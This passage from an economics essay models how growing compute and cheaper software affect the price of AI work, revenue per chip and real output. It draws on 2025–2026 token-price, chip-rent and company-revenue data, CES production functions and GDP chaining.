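Everything so far holds *D* fixed. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* that we can't assume this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies.

He argues that two well-supported economic principles conflict when applied to AGI. When a population grows, the newcomers find new productive things to do, so the demand curve for labor moves outward and labor keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, manufacturers expand production and learn to make it more cheaply, so the supply curve moves outward and the price falls. AGI is both labor and a manufactured product, so the first principle implies a high price for the chips that run it, and the second implies a low price.

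Byrnes concludes that neither principle settles the price of AI labor. If the price is high, manufacturers can make huge profits by adding supply, and if it is low, AI entrepreneurs can make huge profits by finding new uses for that labor. Supply and demand both keep growing, so the price at any moment depends on which has grown faster. In the comments, he says that a trillion hammers in one town would be worthless, whereas a trillion AGIs could look for projects. He also says that if a spell destroyed nearly all chips and allowed only one new one a day, AI labor would be very expensive, however good the software was. He expects the price to end up low, but says that this needs an argument.

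The race has a simple form in the equations. Since p = (D/X)^(1/η), the price of work rises if *D* grows faster than *X*, and falls if *D* grows more slowly. Revenue per chip has a different threshold. For *r* to stay constant, *D* must grow by the factor

(growth factor of Q) / (growth factor of a)^(η−1)

If *a* is constant, *D* has to grow as fast as compute, whatever η is. With ten times as many chips, the market has to be ten times as large. If software improves as well, *D* has to grow less when η is above one and more when it is below one.

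Epoch AI's growth factors for the year to late 2026, 2.6 for compute and about 1.8 for *a*, provide realistic numbers.

| η | Revenue per unit of compute if D is fixed | Yearly growth factor of D that keeps it constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.8 |

With η at 2, the market has to grow by about half each year for chips to keep their revenue. For the price of work to stay constant, the market would have to grow 4.6-fold each year, as fast as total work. If growth falls between these two rates, the price of AI work falls while revenue per chip rises. This is one possible explanation for why an H100 rents for more than it did three years ago. Ordinary economic growth of a few percent a year contributes little, so most of the growth in *D* has to come from AI learning to do new kinds of work and from people, or AI itself, finding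 uses for it.

A modeler should not count the same new uses twice. If a law firm already knows how to use AI to review every old contract and starts doing so once the price drops, that is a movement along the demand curve, which η already covers. If someone invents a service that nobody would have bought last year at any price, *D* has grown. The entrepreneurs in Byrnes's argument fall between these cases, because low prices motivate them but their projects take time. A model can represent them with a higher long-run η or with a *D* that grows when AI is cheap, but it shouldn't do both.

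One commenter on the post noted that supply and demand can move at different speeds in different markets. For example, AI could get much cheaper for translation while staying expensive for running a company. So a model with several kinds of work needs a separate *D* and η for each.

The history of computing suggests that demand can grow much more slowly than supply. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 podcast interview, Shulman estimates that each doubling of compute has brought about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. Measured on a logarithmic scale, this means total revenue rose 15 percent and revenue per unit of compute fell 43 percent with each doubling. These figures include the effect of any growth in *D*. Shulman expects the fraction to rise from a fifth to one or more as AI becomes able to do most tasks.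 If *a* is constant and η is finite, revenue can double with each doubling of compute only if *D* doubles too.

### Two common errors

When demand is elastic, more compute brings in more total revenue, but revenue per unit can still fall too far for new chips to pay for themselves. Confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make. For example, take a chip that earns $500,000 a year and costs $300,000 a year to own and run. If η is 2 and the number of chips grows tenfold, the industry's revenue more than triples, but each chip's revenue falls to $158,000 a year. Each chip then loses $142,000 a year unless chips have become cheaper in the meantime.

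The other error is to multiply the number of AI workers by today's wage. Adding AI workers lowers their marginal product unless other inputs keep up, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that many of those inputs grow slowly. For example, doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimates that the solar energy available on Earth could power AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains for every person alive. Working around the clock at $100 an hour, they would do about $44 billion worth of work a year per person (he rounds up to $50 billion). He describes this as the value at today's prices, so it measures capacity and would be far too high as a revenue forecast. If the supply of such work rose 50,000-fold with *D* fixed and η at 2, the hourly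 price would fall from $100 to about 45 cents, and annual revenue per person would be about $196 million instead of $44 billion. With η at 0.5, it would be less than $20.

Shulman gives arithmetic as a case where this has already happened. Before electronic computers, people called "computers" earned a living by doing arithmetic by hand. The world now uses billions of times as much arithmetic as they supplied, but nobody earns billions of times their wages by supplying it.

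## What token prices, chip rents and revenues showed in 2025 and 2026

No public statistic gives *p* or *a* for the whole AI industry, but tokens are enough to estimate their product, *r*. A chip's revenue per hour is the number of tokens it serves in that hour times the price per token. If a task takes 1,000 tokens, it costs 1,000 times as much as one token, but the chip finishes a thousandth as many tasks as tokens. The 1,000 cancels out, so tokens work for *r* even though they are a poor unit for *p*.

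In 2026 token prices fell by about half while chip rents rose. Whether token revenue per chip rose or fell depends on how many more tokens each chip produced, which sellers don't publish.

### Token prices fell and spending stalled

Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, tracks what US businesses actually pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that this price fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports a 48 percent fall from a late February peak of $1.22 to late October, which implies a price of about $0.63. The two peaks probably differ because Ramp revises its data when late transactions arrive. On November 11, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported a 21 percent drop in a month, which would put the price a little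 above $0.50.

A broader index fell more steeply. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* weights more than 300 models by use, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It fell 69 percent, from a peak of $2.07 in late May to $0.65 on November 21.

By late summer 2026, businesses were buying more tokens at these prices without spending much more money. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly token spending rose thirteenfold from January 2025 to January 2026. In August and September 2026, spending was flat even though usage kept rising, which Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips had never happened before. In October, AI spending rose 1.65 percent, and token spending grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic.

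By Kharazian's figures, 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In that group, median spending per employee fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, a drop that made headlines, but then reached about $10,200 in October. The October figure fits poorly with Kharazian's remark, which Phillips (2026) quotes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that the heaviest users are slowing their spending the fastest.

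Ramp's data also cover only part of the market. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) notes that corporate card data exclude direct deals with large companies and sales through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Ramp's figures also differ from those in EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which reports that spending grew by 40 percent in October and 8 percent in November.

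### Chip rents rose

Silicon Data's index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour to $2.36 by June 2025, according to AI CERTs. By November 2026, Silicon Data put the index at $3.10, 31 percent above that low. The company listed the A100, which dates from 2020, at $1.64 and the newer B200 at $6.94.

The B200's rent rose fastest in the spring. Tunguz (2026) reported at the time that, on a different index, it went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz puts the rise for neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI chips, at 48 percent over the year to November.

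Company announcements also show rising prices. 龙 reports in *AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲* that the neocloud CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 percent in July. Its competitor Nebius signed ordinary contracts in the second quarter at more than $20 million a year per megawatt of capacity, up from about $12 million.

These rents are for new contracts, and they depend heavily on the contract's length. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared disclosed deals and found that a gigawatt of AI data center earns about $40 billion a year on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 billion to $18.7 billion a year on five-year contracts. Part of the gap may reflect when the companies signed, and owners accept less for certainty. The gap also suggests that few people expect current rents to last. At the top five-year price, a gigawatt earns $93.5 billion in total, so if the first year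 is worth $40 billion, the other four are worth about $13 billion each.

### How many more tokens must a chip serve?

When the price fell from $1.15 to $0.68, a chip had to serve 1.69 times as many tokens (1.15/0.68) to earn the same amount per hour. At the November price of a little over $0.50, it had to serve about 2.2 times as many as in March.

A seller that rents its chips needs more than that if the rent rises too. The next table follows an illustrative seller that pays $2.10 an hour for a chip in March. By September the token price has fallen to $0.68, and the rent has risen by 48 percent. (That is a full year's rise in the neocloud figures, so it is probably too much for six months.)

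| | Tokens served per hour | Revenue per hour | Rent per hour | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3.0 million | $3.45 | $2.10 | $1.35 |
| September, same throughput | 3.0 million | $2.04 | $3.11 | −$1.07 |
| September, 1.69 times | 5.1 million | $3.45 | $3.11 | $0.34 |
| September, 2.5 times | 7.5 million | $5.10 | $3.11 | $1.99 |

If throughput (tokens served per hour) stays the same, the seller loses money on every chip. If throughput rises to 1.69 times its old level, revenue per chip-hour is the same as before, but most of it goes to rent. The seller keeps its old margin of 39 percent only if each chip serves 2.5 times as many tokens per hour.

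By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures, the work AI agents do per unit of compute rose by a factor of about 1.8 in a year, or 1.34 in six months. A second rough estimate comes from Google's API, through which developers use its models. It served 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, according to *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026). If the compute behind the API grew at the worldwide rate of 2.6 times a year, tokens per unit of compute also rose by a factor of about 1.8. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, names better software and custom hardware as sources of such gains at the company.

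A 34 percent gain in six months is about half the 69 percent that the price fall required. The rest would have to come from changes in the mix of tokens that businesses buy.

### Cheaper models, stored text and price cuts

The average price can fall without any seller changing its prices. In Ramp's data for April 2026, businesses paid $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.62 for the mid-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that uses only Opus and then moves half of its tokens to Sonnet lowers its average price by 19 percent.

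Caching has a similar effect. An AI agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, and the provider can cache the processed text instead of processing it again. Cached tokens cost up to 90 percent less. At the full 90 percent discount, if the cached share of a company's tokens rises from 50 to 80 percent, its average price per token falls from 55 to 28 percent of the uncached price.

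Smaller models and cached text need less computing per token, so a chip can serve more tokens. The price per token can therefore fall without lowering revenue per chip-hour. This effect is partly included in higher throughput, so a modeler who adds it separately may count the gain twice.

Ramp's data allow a rough estimate of how much the move to cheaper models lowered the average token price. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. In September they accounted for 67.7 percent of spending, so a frontier token cost about 2.6 times as much as a standard one. At that price ratio, the drop in share lowers the average price by only 7 percent.

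Actual prices fell much further over those weeks. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that from August 1 to early September, the average price fell by 38 percent at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and by 22 percent at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Switching between the two tiers can explain only a small part of this. OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, and Anthropic had also announced cuts. Caching and switches between models in the same tier probably explain some of the rest, but Ramp's published figures don't separate them.

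### Training, investors' money and shortages

A company that trains a model pays rent for the chip but sells no tokens from it, so training demand can add to rents. But it can explain why rents rose while token prices fell only if throughput also rose, because companies choose between training and serving. If training paid better, they would move chips out of serving until the two paid equally, and the smaller supply of tokens would push token prices up.

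Investors' money can keep chip rents above the revenue the chips currently generate. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's loss would more than double in 2026, to $17 billion. A company losing that much pays for part of its compute with investors' money, so the rent partly reflects expected future revenue.

Memory prices and power constraints are more direct evidence of shortages. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that contract prices for two common types of memory would reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added memory cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers, which tightened the GPU rental market. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes CoreWeave's A100 contracts, which run into 2029, partly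 to power constraints.

A shortage of chips would normally raise token prices as well as chip rents. The best explanation for token prices falling while rents rose is that each chip served more tokens, which made tokens cheaper, and demand grew faster than manufacturers could add chips, which pushed up rents. In the demand equations, this is the case where *D*, the size of the market, grows fast enough to raise revenue per chip but too slowly to keep the price of the work from falling. Nobody has measured how much training and investors' money add to the rise in rents.

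### Are sellers losing money on tokens?

Comparing token prices with chip rents does not give a profit margin, because one is per token and the other is per hour. In the table above, the same prices produce either a loss of $1.07 an hour or a profit of $1.99 an hour, depending on throughput. The diverging prices therefore don't establish Phillips's claim that AI already costs more to produce than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is widening.

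Tunguz takes the opposite view. AI companies shrink their models, reuse past answers and send easy questions to smaller models, and he says each of these lowers the cost of a token faster than rents rise. He doesn't give figures for that cost, and he lists as an open question for 2027 whether AI companies can keep gross margins above 40 percent.

Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running an open-weight model on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy. If they are busy half the time, the cost doubles to $0.24 to $0.70.

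Open-weight tokens also sell for much less than the average token. In figures that Dubach cites, they make up 19 percent of the tokens that large companies use and 4 percent of the spending, so they cost about a fifth of the average. Applied to Silicon Data's $0.65, that is about $0.14, which is near the bottom of Ornn's range even for chips that never stand idle. (Ornn counts only output tokens, which cost more to produce than the average token, so the true comparison is somewhat kinder to sellers.)

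A squeeze is therefore plausible for companies that sell interchangeable tokens on newly rented chips. It is less plausible for Anthropic, which was still getting 90 cents in September, and for companies that signed long contracts before rents rose. Any of these companies can still lose money overall, because the margin on serving tokens excludes training costs.

### Revenue per gigawatt at OpenAI and Anthropic

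Company accounts provide a second way to estimate *r*, without token prices. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI published three years of figures for its annualized revenue and its compute, measured in gigawatts of power.

| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
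| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt hardly changed while its compute grew 9.5-fold. No comparable figure for its compute in 2026 seems to be public, so the series can't show whether revenue per gigawatt stayed steady after that year's price cuts.

A gigawatt of newer chips does more calculations than a gigawatt of older ones. If OpenAI's average chip did 40 percent more calculations per watt each year (an illustrative figure), constant revenue per gigawatt would mean revenue per calculation fell 29 percent a year. If *Q* is measured in calculations, the OpenAI series is evidence of a falling *r*.

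Friar writes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought in revenue faster. That may be right, since compute was scarce, but the numbers would look the same if OpenAI had ordered compute in proportion to the revenue it expected. They also give only the average revenue per gigawatt, while an investor needs to know how much revenue the next gigawatt will add.

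OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt was $10.5 billion. That is within the range that owners charge for a gigawatt on five-year contracts, and about a quarter of the short-term price. An AI company earning that much per gigawatt could not pay the rents of late 2026 on all its compute out of sales.

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, rising 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tunguz's account of its filing to go public. Net revenue retention was 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic's revenue per unit of compute rose unless its compute also grew at least 13.6-fold. For comparison, the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold in a year.

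Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt can't be calculated without a figure for its compute. Its half-year revenue is equivalent to $32.6 billion a year, which would take about 3.1 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt. If Anthropic used less than that, it earned more per gigawatt than OpenAI did in 2025.

One company's ratio can also rise because it wins customers from another. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. A growth model should use the ratio for the whole industry, and Anthropic's growth overstates the industry's if part of it came from customers won from OpenAI.

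### Why the published elasticities are unreliable

To predict *r*, a modeler also needs the elasticity η, and Tunguz offers one. From Ramp's data he concludes that a 1 percent fall in price leads to 4.3 percent more tokens. The figure is the logarithm of the growth in volume (11.1-fold) divided by the logarithm of the fall in price (43 percent):

ln(11.1) / −ln(0.57) = 4.3

But he also states that spending grew 4.7-fold. The average price is spending divided by volume, so it fell to 4.7/11.1, or 0.42, of its earlier level, a drop of 58 percent. With that price change, the ratio is 2.8. His figure of 6.8 for OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has the same problem. Volume there grew 50-fold and spending 21-fold, which gives a ratio of 4.5.

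The mismatch also appears in Ramp's weekly series, as Tunguz charts it. From January 2025 to November 2026, volume grew 84.8-fold, spending grew 28.8-fold and the price fell to 0.46 of its starting level, but dividing spending growth by volume growth gives 0.34. Ramp's price series probably uses different weights or covers different purchases than its volume and spending series.

| Data | Growth in tokens | Fall in price | Ratio |
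|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz, price as stated | 11.1 times | 43% | 4.3 |
| Tunguz, price from spending and volume | 11.1 times | 58% | 2.8 |
| Ramp since January 2025, price as charted | 84.8 times | 54% | 5.7 |
| Ramp since January 2025, price from spending and volume | 84.8 times | 66% | 4.1 |
| Ramp, October 2026 | about 1.3 times | 21% | 1.1 |
| EconoTimes, November 2026 | 1.79 times | 39% | 1.2 |

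(The growth in tokens for October comes from the 1.65 percent rise in spending and the 21 percent fall in price, whose dates don't quite match.)

Even a correctly calculated ratio isn't an elasticity, because *D* was changing at the same time as the price. With the demand curve X = D·p^(−η), the ratio is

ratio = η + (growth of ln D) / (fall of ln p)

The ratio equals η only if *D* stays the same. Otherwise, many combinations fit the same data. These all reproduce Tunguz's 11.1-fold growth in volume and 4.7-fold growth in spending:

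| If η is | D must have grown by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 2.8 | 1.0 |

Ramp's history shows how much *D* can move. If the token price was a little above $0.50 in November 2026, and that was 0.46 of its January 2025 level, it started at roughly $1.10, close to its peak in early 2026. In the 14 months or so from January 2025 to that peak, the price ended about where it began while spending rose more than tenfold. That growth can be explained by better models and new uses, but not by a lower token price. A newer example is customer support, whose share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October.

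The same objection applies to Anthropic. Tunguz infers an elasticity well above one because Anthropic's quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 percent after Claude Opus 4.5 cut the cost per task in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 was a new model, so buyers got a different product as well as a lower cost. According to an AI-written summary in SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), Anthropic also stated in its filing that price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. That would suggest an elasticity below one, unless the figure is just the price cuts multiplied by the volume sold.

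Changes in the number of tokens per task distort these ratios further. A single seller's ratio also includes customers who switch from its competitors, which adds nothing to total industry demand.

A more careful estimate is much lower. Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud and found short-run elasticities "just above one", according to Dubach. He explains the result with a bank that budgets $2 million for AI contract review. When the price falls by 90 percent, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million, because nobody wants to ask for a bigger budget for something that just got cheaper. He also gives the counterargument that nearly free tokens lead developers to build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task. Building such agents takes time, so a short-run estimate would miss this effect.

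For the short run, a modeler can set η to about one and treat the growth of *D* as a separate assumption. Revenue per unit of compute is then D/Q, which holds steady only if the market grows as fast as compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the market must grow 8.3 percent a month to keep up. EconoTimes' figure for November is almost that high. Ramp's businesses increased their spending by only about 2 percent over the three months from August to October, during which compute would have grown by 27 percent. At those rates, their spending per unit of the world's compute fell by about 20 percent, after rising roughly fivefold in the year to January 2026.

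## Calculating how much real output the extra compute adds

If AI gives a drug company ten times as many molecule designs, the company will bring less than ten times as many drugs to market, because it still has to make the compounds, recruit patients and wait for trial results. The task count *X* grows tenfold, but real output *Y* grows by less, and how much less depends on the company's inputs other than cognitive work. To calculate the growth in *Y*, a modeler has to choose a functional form for *F*, which turns cognitive work and the other inputs into final goods and services.

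### An economy with two inputs

Let *Z* stand for everything else: physical work, machines, land, energy and waiting time. Jones and Tonetti combine inputs with a constant-elasticity function, which works like an average, and so do Bontadini and colleagues. The elasticity of substitution σ determines how close the average is to the scarcer input. When σ is low, output stays close to the scarcer input, however abundant the other one is.

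With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the function is the same average that gives the speed of a round trip. Suppose someone cycles a mile at 10 miles an hour, gets a flat tire and pushes the bike home at 1 mile an hour. The two miles take 66 minutes, so the average speed is 1.82 miles an hour. A faster bike would raise the average very little, because even if the ride out took no time, the average would be only 2 miles an hour.

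In symbols, with equal weights of 0.5, the function is

Y = (0.5·X^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5·Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Doubling both inputs doubles output. With *Z* fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to 2X/(X+1) when σ is 0.5, and to (0.5√X + 0.5)² when σ is 2. In a competitive market, the price is the slope of this function:

p = ∂Y/∂X = 0.5·(Y/X)^(1/σ)

| σ | Cognitive work X | Real output Y | Price of the work p | Revenue pX | Revenue as a share of output |
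|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 0.0165 | 0.165 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 4.33 | 0.329 | 3.29 | 76% |
| 2 | 100 | 30.25 | 0.275 | 27.5 | 91% |

When σ is 0.5, ten times as much cognitive work raises output by 82 percent and cuts the revenue from that work by two thirds. If *a* is constant, revenue per unit of compute falls by 97 percent. So a modeler would conclude that AI's contribution had shrunk if they judged it by revenue, or grown tenfold if they counted tasks.

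The price still correctly measures how much output a little more work adds. At X = 10, another 0.1 units of work raise output by 0.0016, as a price of 0.0165 implies. An investor deciding whether to add one chip needs this price.

When σ is 2, output and revenue both rise, but counting tasks still overstates the growth in output, because a tenfold rise in tasks raises output only 4.33-fold. The price of the work falls more and more slowly and never drops below 0.25. When σ is 1, output is the square root of *X* and revenue is always half of output, so a tenfold rise in tasks multiplies both by 3.16.

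In the table, *X* is all cognitive work, including the work people do, so a tenfold rise in compute increases *X* only slightly while people still do most of that work.

A modeler who has chosen σ can't choose the demand elasticity η independently. Let *s* be the revenue share in the last column (in this section *s* always means that share, not the share of revenue that firms reinvest). If *X* rises by 1 percent, *Y* rises by *s* percent, so Y/X falls by (1−s) percent and the price falls by (1−s)/σ percent. The elasticity of demand is therefore

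η = σ/(1−s)

When σ is 0.5, η falls from 1 at the start to 0.55 when *X* reaches 10. When σ is 2, η rises from 4 to 8.3 over the same range. A model that sets η at 2 in its revenue equations and σ at 0.5 in its production function is inconsistent unless cognitive work accounts for 75 percent of output.

### Most of the gain goes to buyers

When cognitive work is added one unit at a time in the earlier σ = 0.5 case, the second unit raises output by 0.33, the third by 0.17 and the tenth by 0.018. Each of the ten units sells for 0.0165, the marginal product at ten units.

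The nine extra units add 0.82 to output in total. Their sellers receive 0.15 for them.

| | Change when X rises from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Real output | +0.82 |
| Revenue of those who sell cognitive work | −0.33 |
| Income of the owners of everything else | +1.15 |

Buyers gain 1.15, more than the whole increase in output. Of this, 0.67 is the difference between what the new units are worth to them and what they pay. The other 0.48 is a discount on the unit they were already buying, and it comes out of the pockets of its sellers. The discount makes nobody richer on balance, so a modeler who adds up buyers' savings without subtracting sellers' losses will overstate the gain. (In this economy the buyers are firms that combine *X* with *Z*. They compete for the fixed supply of *Z*, so the gain ends up with its owners.)

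A commenter on the LessWrong post *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean* (Wentworth, 2021) gives an example of how small the total gain can be relative to the fall in price. Everyone needs one medical device, which costs $100 a year, until someone invents a pill that does the same job for a cent. The treatment is now 10,000 times cheaper, but each person is only $99.99 a year richer because nobody wants a second pill.

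### When the price is wrong about the next unit

A monopoly, the usual example of a misleading price, mainly distorts the amount of cognitive work here. In the σ = 0.5 economy, revenue from cognitive work is highest at X = 1, so a single seller with enough chips for ten units would leave nine tenths of them idle, even if running them cost nothing. Output would stay at 1 instead of rising to 1.82. The price would still equal what the last unit sold adds to output, 0.5.

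A modeler who infers the marginal product of compute from a monopolist's bids for chips will set it too low, so the price of the finished work is the better guide. The monopolist would pay nothing for another chip, although the chip's work would add 0.5 per unit to output. With σ at 2 it would want to expand, but at X = 1 another unit of work would bring it only 0.375, because selling that unit lowers the price of the others.

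Powerful buyers distort prices. If a large company is the only customer for some kind of AI work, it can hold the price below what the work adds. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) proposes weighting each good's growth by its marginal value to users instead of by its price.

Because of spillovers, the price paid for AI work can understate or overstate the real output it adds. Suppose an AI system finds a cheaper way to make a battery, which is worth $50,000 to the company that paid for the research and $20,000 to competitors who copy it. The company will pay at most $50,000, so the price leaves out at least $20,000 of the benefit. But if two companies in a lawsuit each willingly spend $50,000 on AI lawyers to counter the other's, the extra work may add no real output.

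Free services get no weight, however useful they are. Trammell describes GDP-B, a project in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to fill this gap by surveying people about how much money they would accept to give up a product, especially free software.

Some unpaid work lowers measured output. If someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return prepares it with a $20 AI tool instead, the return still gets done, but GDP falls by $280. If the accountant finds other work, the economy gains, but only that other work shows up in GDP.

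### A good's share of spending sets its weight in growth

In a competitive market dY/dQ equals *r*. Multiply both sides by Q/Y, and the result is the percentage by which output grows when compute grows by 1 percent:

(dY/Y)/(dQ/Q) = rQ/Y

The right-hand side is AI revenue divided by total output (GDP), which economists call the AI sector's Domar weight. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the same result for better technology. In its model, while AI is replacing labor, a 1 percent rise in the productivity of automation raises GDP by 1 percent times the AI sector's Domar weight. Since *X* is the product of *a* and *Q*, extra work adds the same amount to output whether it comes from software or from chips.

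If AI revenue is 1 percent of output, 10 percent more compute adds about 0.1 percent to output. For larger increases, the modeler has to account for changes in that share. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold rise in *X* adds 82 percent to output, the second adds 9 percent and the third adds 0.9 percent. With σ at 2, the share grows, and each tenfold rise multiplies output by more than the one before.

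Light is the classic case of a good whose weight in GDP shrank as it got cheaper. John Cochrane points out in *Gordon on Growth* (2016) that light has become thousands of times cheaper since the age of candles, and that people now spend a trivial part of GDP on it. If its price halved again, hardly anyone would notice the difference in their budget.

The share also gives a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if technology made some group of tasks infinitely productive and left the rest unchanged. When σ is below one, output rises by the factor

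(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the group's share of GDP today. In the two-input economy, a share of one half and a σ of 0.5 give a factor of 2. No amount of cognitive work can do more for that economy than doubling both inputs would.

They apply the formula to software, at 2 percent of GDP, and to cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP for the purpose of the exercise:

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
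|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive labor (33% of GDP) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

With σ at 0.3, the value behind their main historical results, infinitely productive cognitive labor would raise output by about 19 percent. (The draft says 18.)

In the slides for a 2026 talk, Jones gives a simpler rule, which is that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by a percentage equal to that task's share of GDP. The rule is accurate only when the share is small and σ is close to 0.5. For cognitive labor at a third of GDP, it would give a 33 percent increase, while the full formula gives 50 percent.

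The ceiling is based on today's division of tasks. Output can keep rising if machines take over more of the remaining tasks or if *Z* grows, so a model that holds *Z* at 1 for decades will understate growth.

For σ, Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labor, but that estimate is for capital in general. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), whether the relevant elasticity exceeds one is contested, and it may not be stable.

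In principle, σ can be estimated from spending shares. In the two-input economy, the income of *X* divided by the income of *Z* equals *X* to the power (σ−1)/σ, so a tenfold rise in *X* cuts the ratio to a tenth of its previous value when σ is 0.5 and more than triples it when σ is 2. If AI gets cheaper and its share of spending rises, that suggests σ is above one. But the share can also rise because AI has learned to do new things, which also makes estimates of η from token sales unreliable.

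Bontadini and colleagues point out that firms have to reorganize before they can make good use of cheap AI, and until they have, the observed shares understate the long-run response. They also warn that even a good estimate of σ isn't enough to determine how much output rises, because AI may be doing tasks that weren't holding production back.

### Four growth rates for the same economy

So far the economy has had one final good, which statisticians could count. Output is harder to measure when people consume cognitive work directly, as tutoring, medical advice or entertainment. In that case, we can treat *X* and *Z* as two final goods and use the function *Y* to describe how well off people are with any combination of them.

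In the σ = 0.5 case, both goods start at a price of 0.5. After *X* grows tenfold, its price falls to 0.0165 and the price of *Z* rises to 1.65. To measure growth, a statistician has to add quantities of the two goods, and the result depends on which prices the statistician uses as weights.

| Prices used | Value at the start | Value at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prices | 1.00 | 5.50 | 5.5-fold |
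| Closing prices | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.09-fold |
| Geometric mean of the two results | | | 2.45-fold |
| Continuous chaining | | | 1.82-fold |

Using opening prices overstates the growth in real output, because it counts all ten units of *X* as worth as much as the first. Using closing prices understates it, because it counts them all as worth as little as the last, even though the first was worth far more when it was the only one. The geometric mean of the two growth factors (the square root of their product) is a compromise, but a crude one after a change this large.

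Chaining means splitting the period into short steps, measuring growth in each with the prices of the time, and multiplying the results. With ever shorter steps, growth at each moment becomes the average growth of the goods' quantities, weighted by their shares of spending. In the example, the share of *X* is 1/(X+1), so

growth of ln Y = (1/(X+1)) × growth of ln X

Adding this up from X = 1 to X = 10 gives ln(20/11), which is a factor of 1.82.

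The steps don't have to be very short. If *X* grows at a steady rate and the statistician takes the geometric mean in each step, two steps give 2.01, four give 1.87 and twelve give 1.82.

Trammell proves in general that if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that people spend the same proportions of their budgets on each good however rich they are, then continuous chaining measures the growth of well-being exactly, up to the choice of scale. The order in which the goods grow also doesn't matter.

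Continuous chaining includes the 0.67 that buyers gained on the nine new units, because it values each unit at the price when it arrived. The common complaint that GDP leaves out the surplus buyers get from cheaper goods is therefore only partly right. Chaining does leave out the surplus on a product that is already cheap or free when it first appears, because buyers never paid a high price for it.

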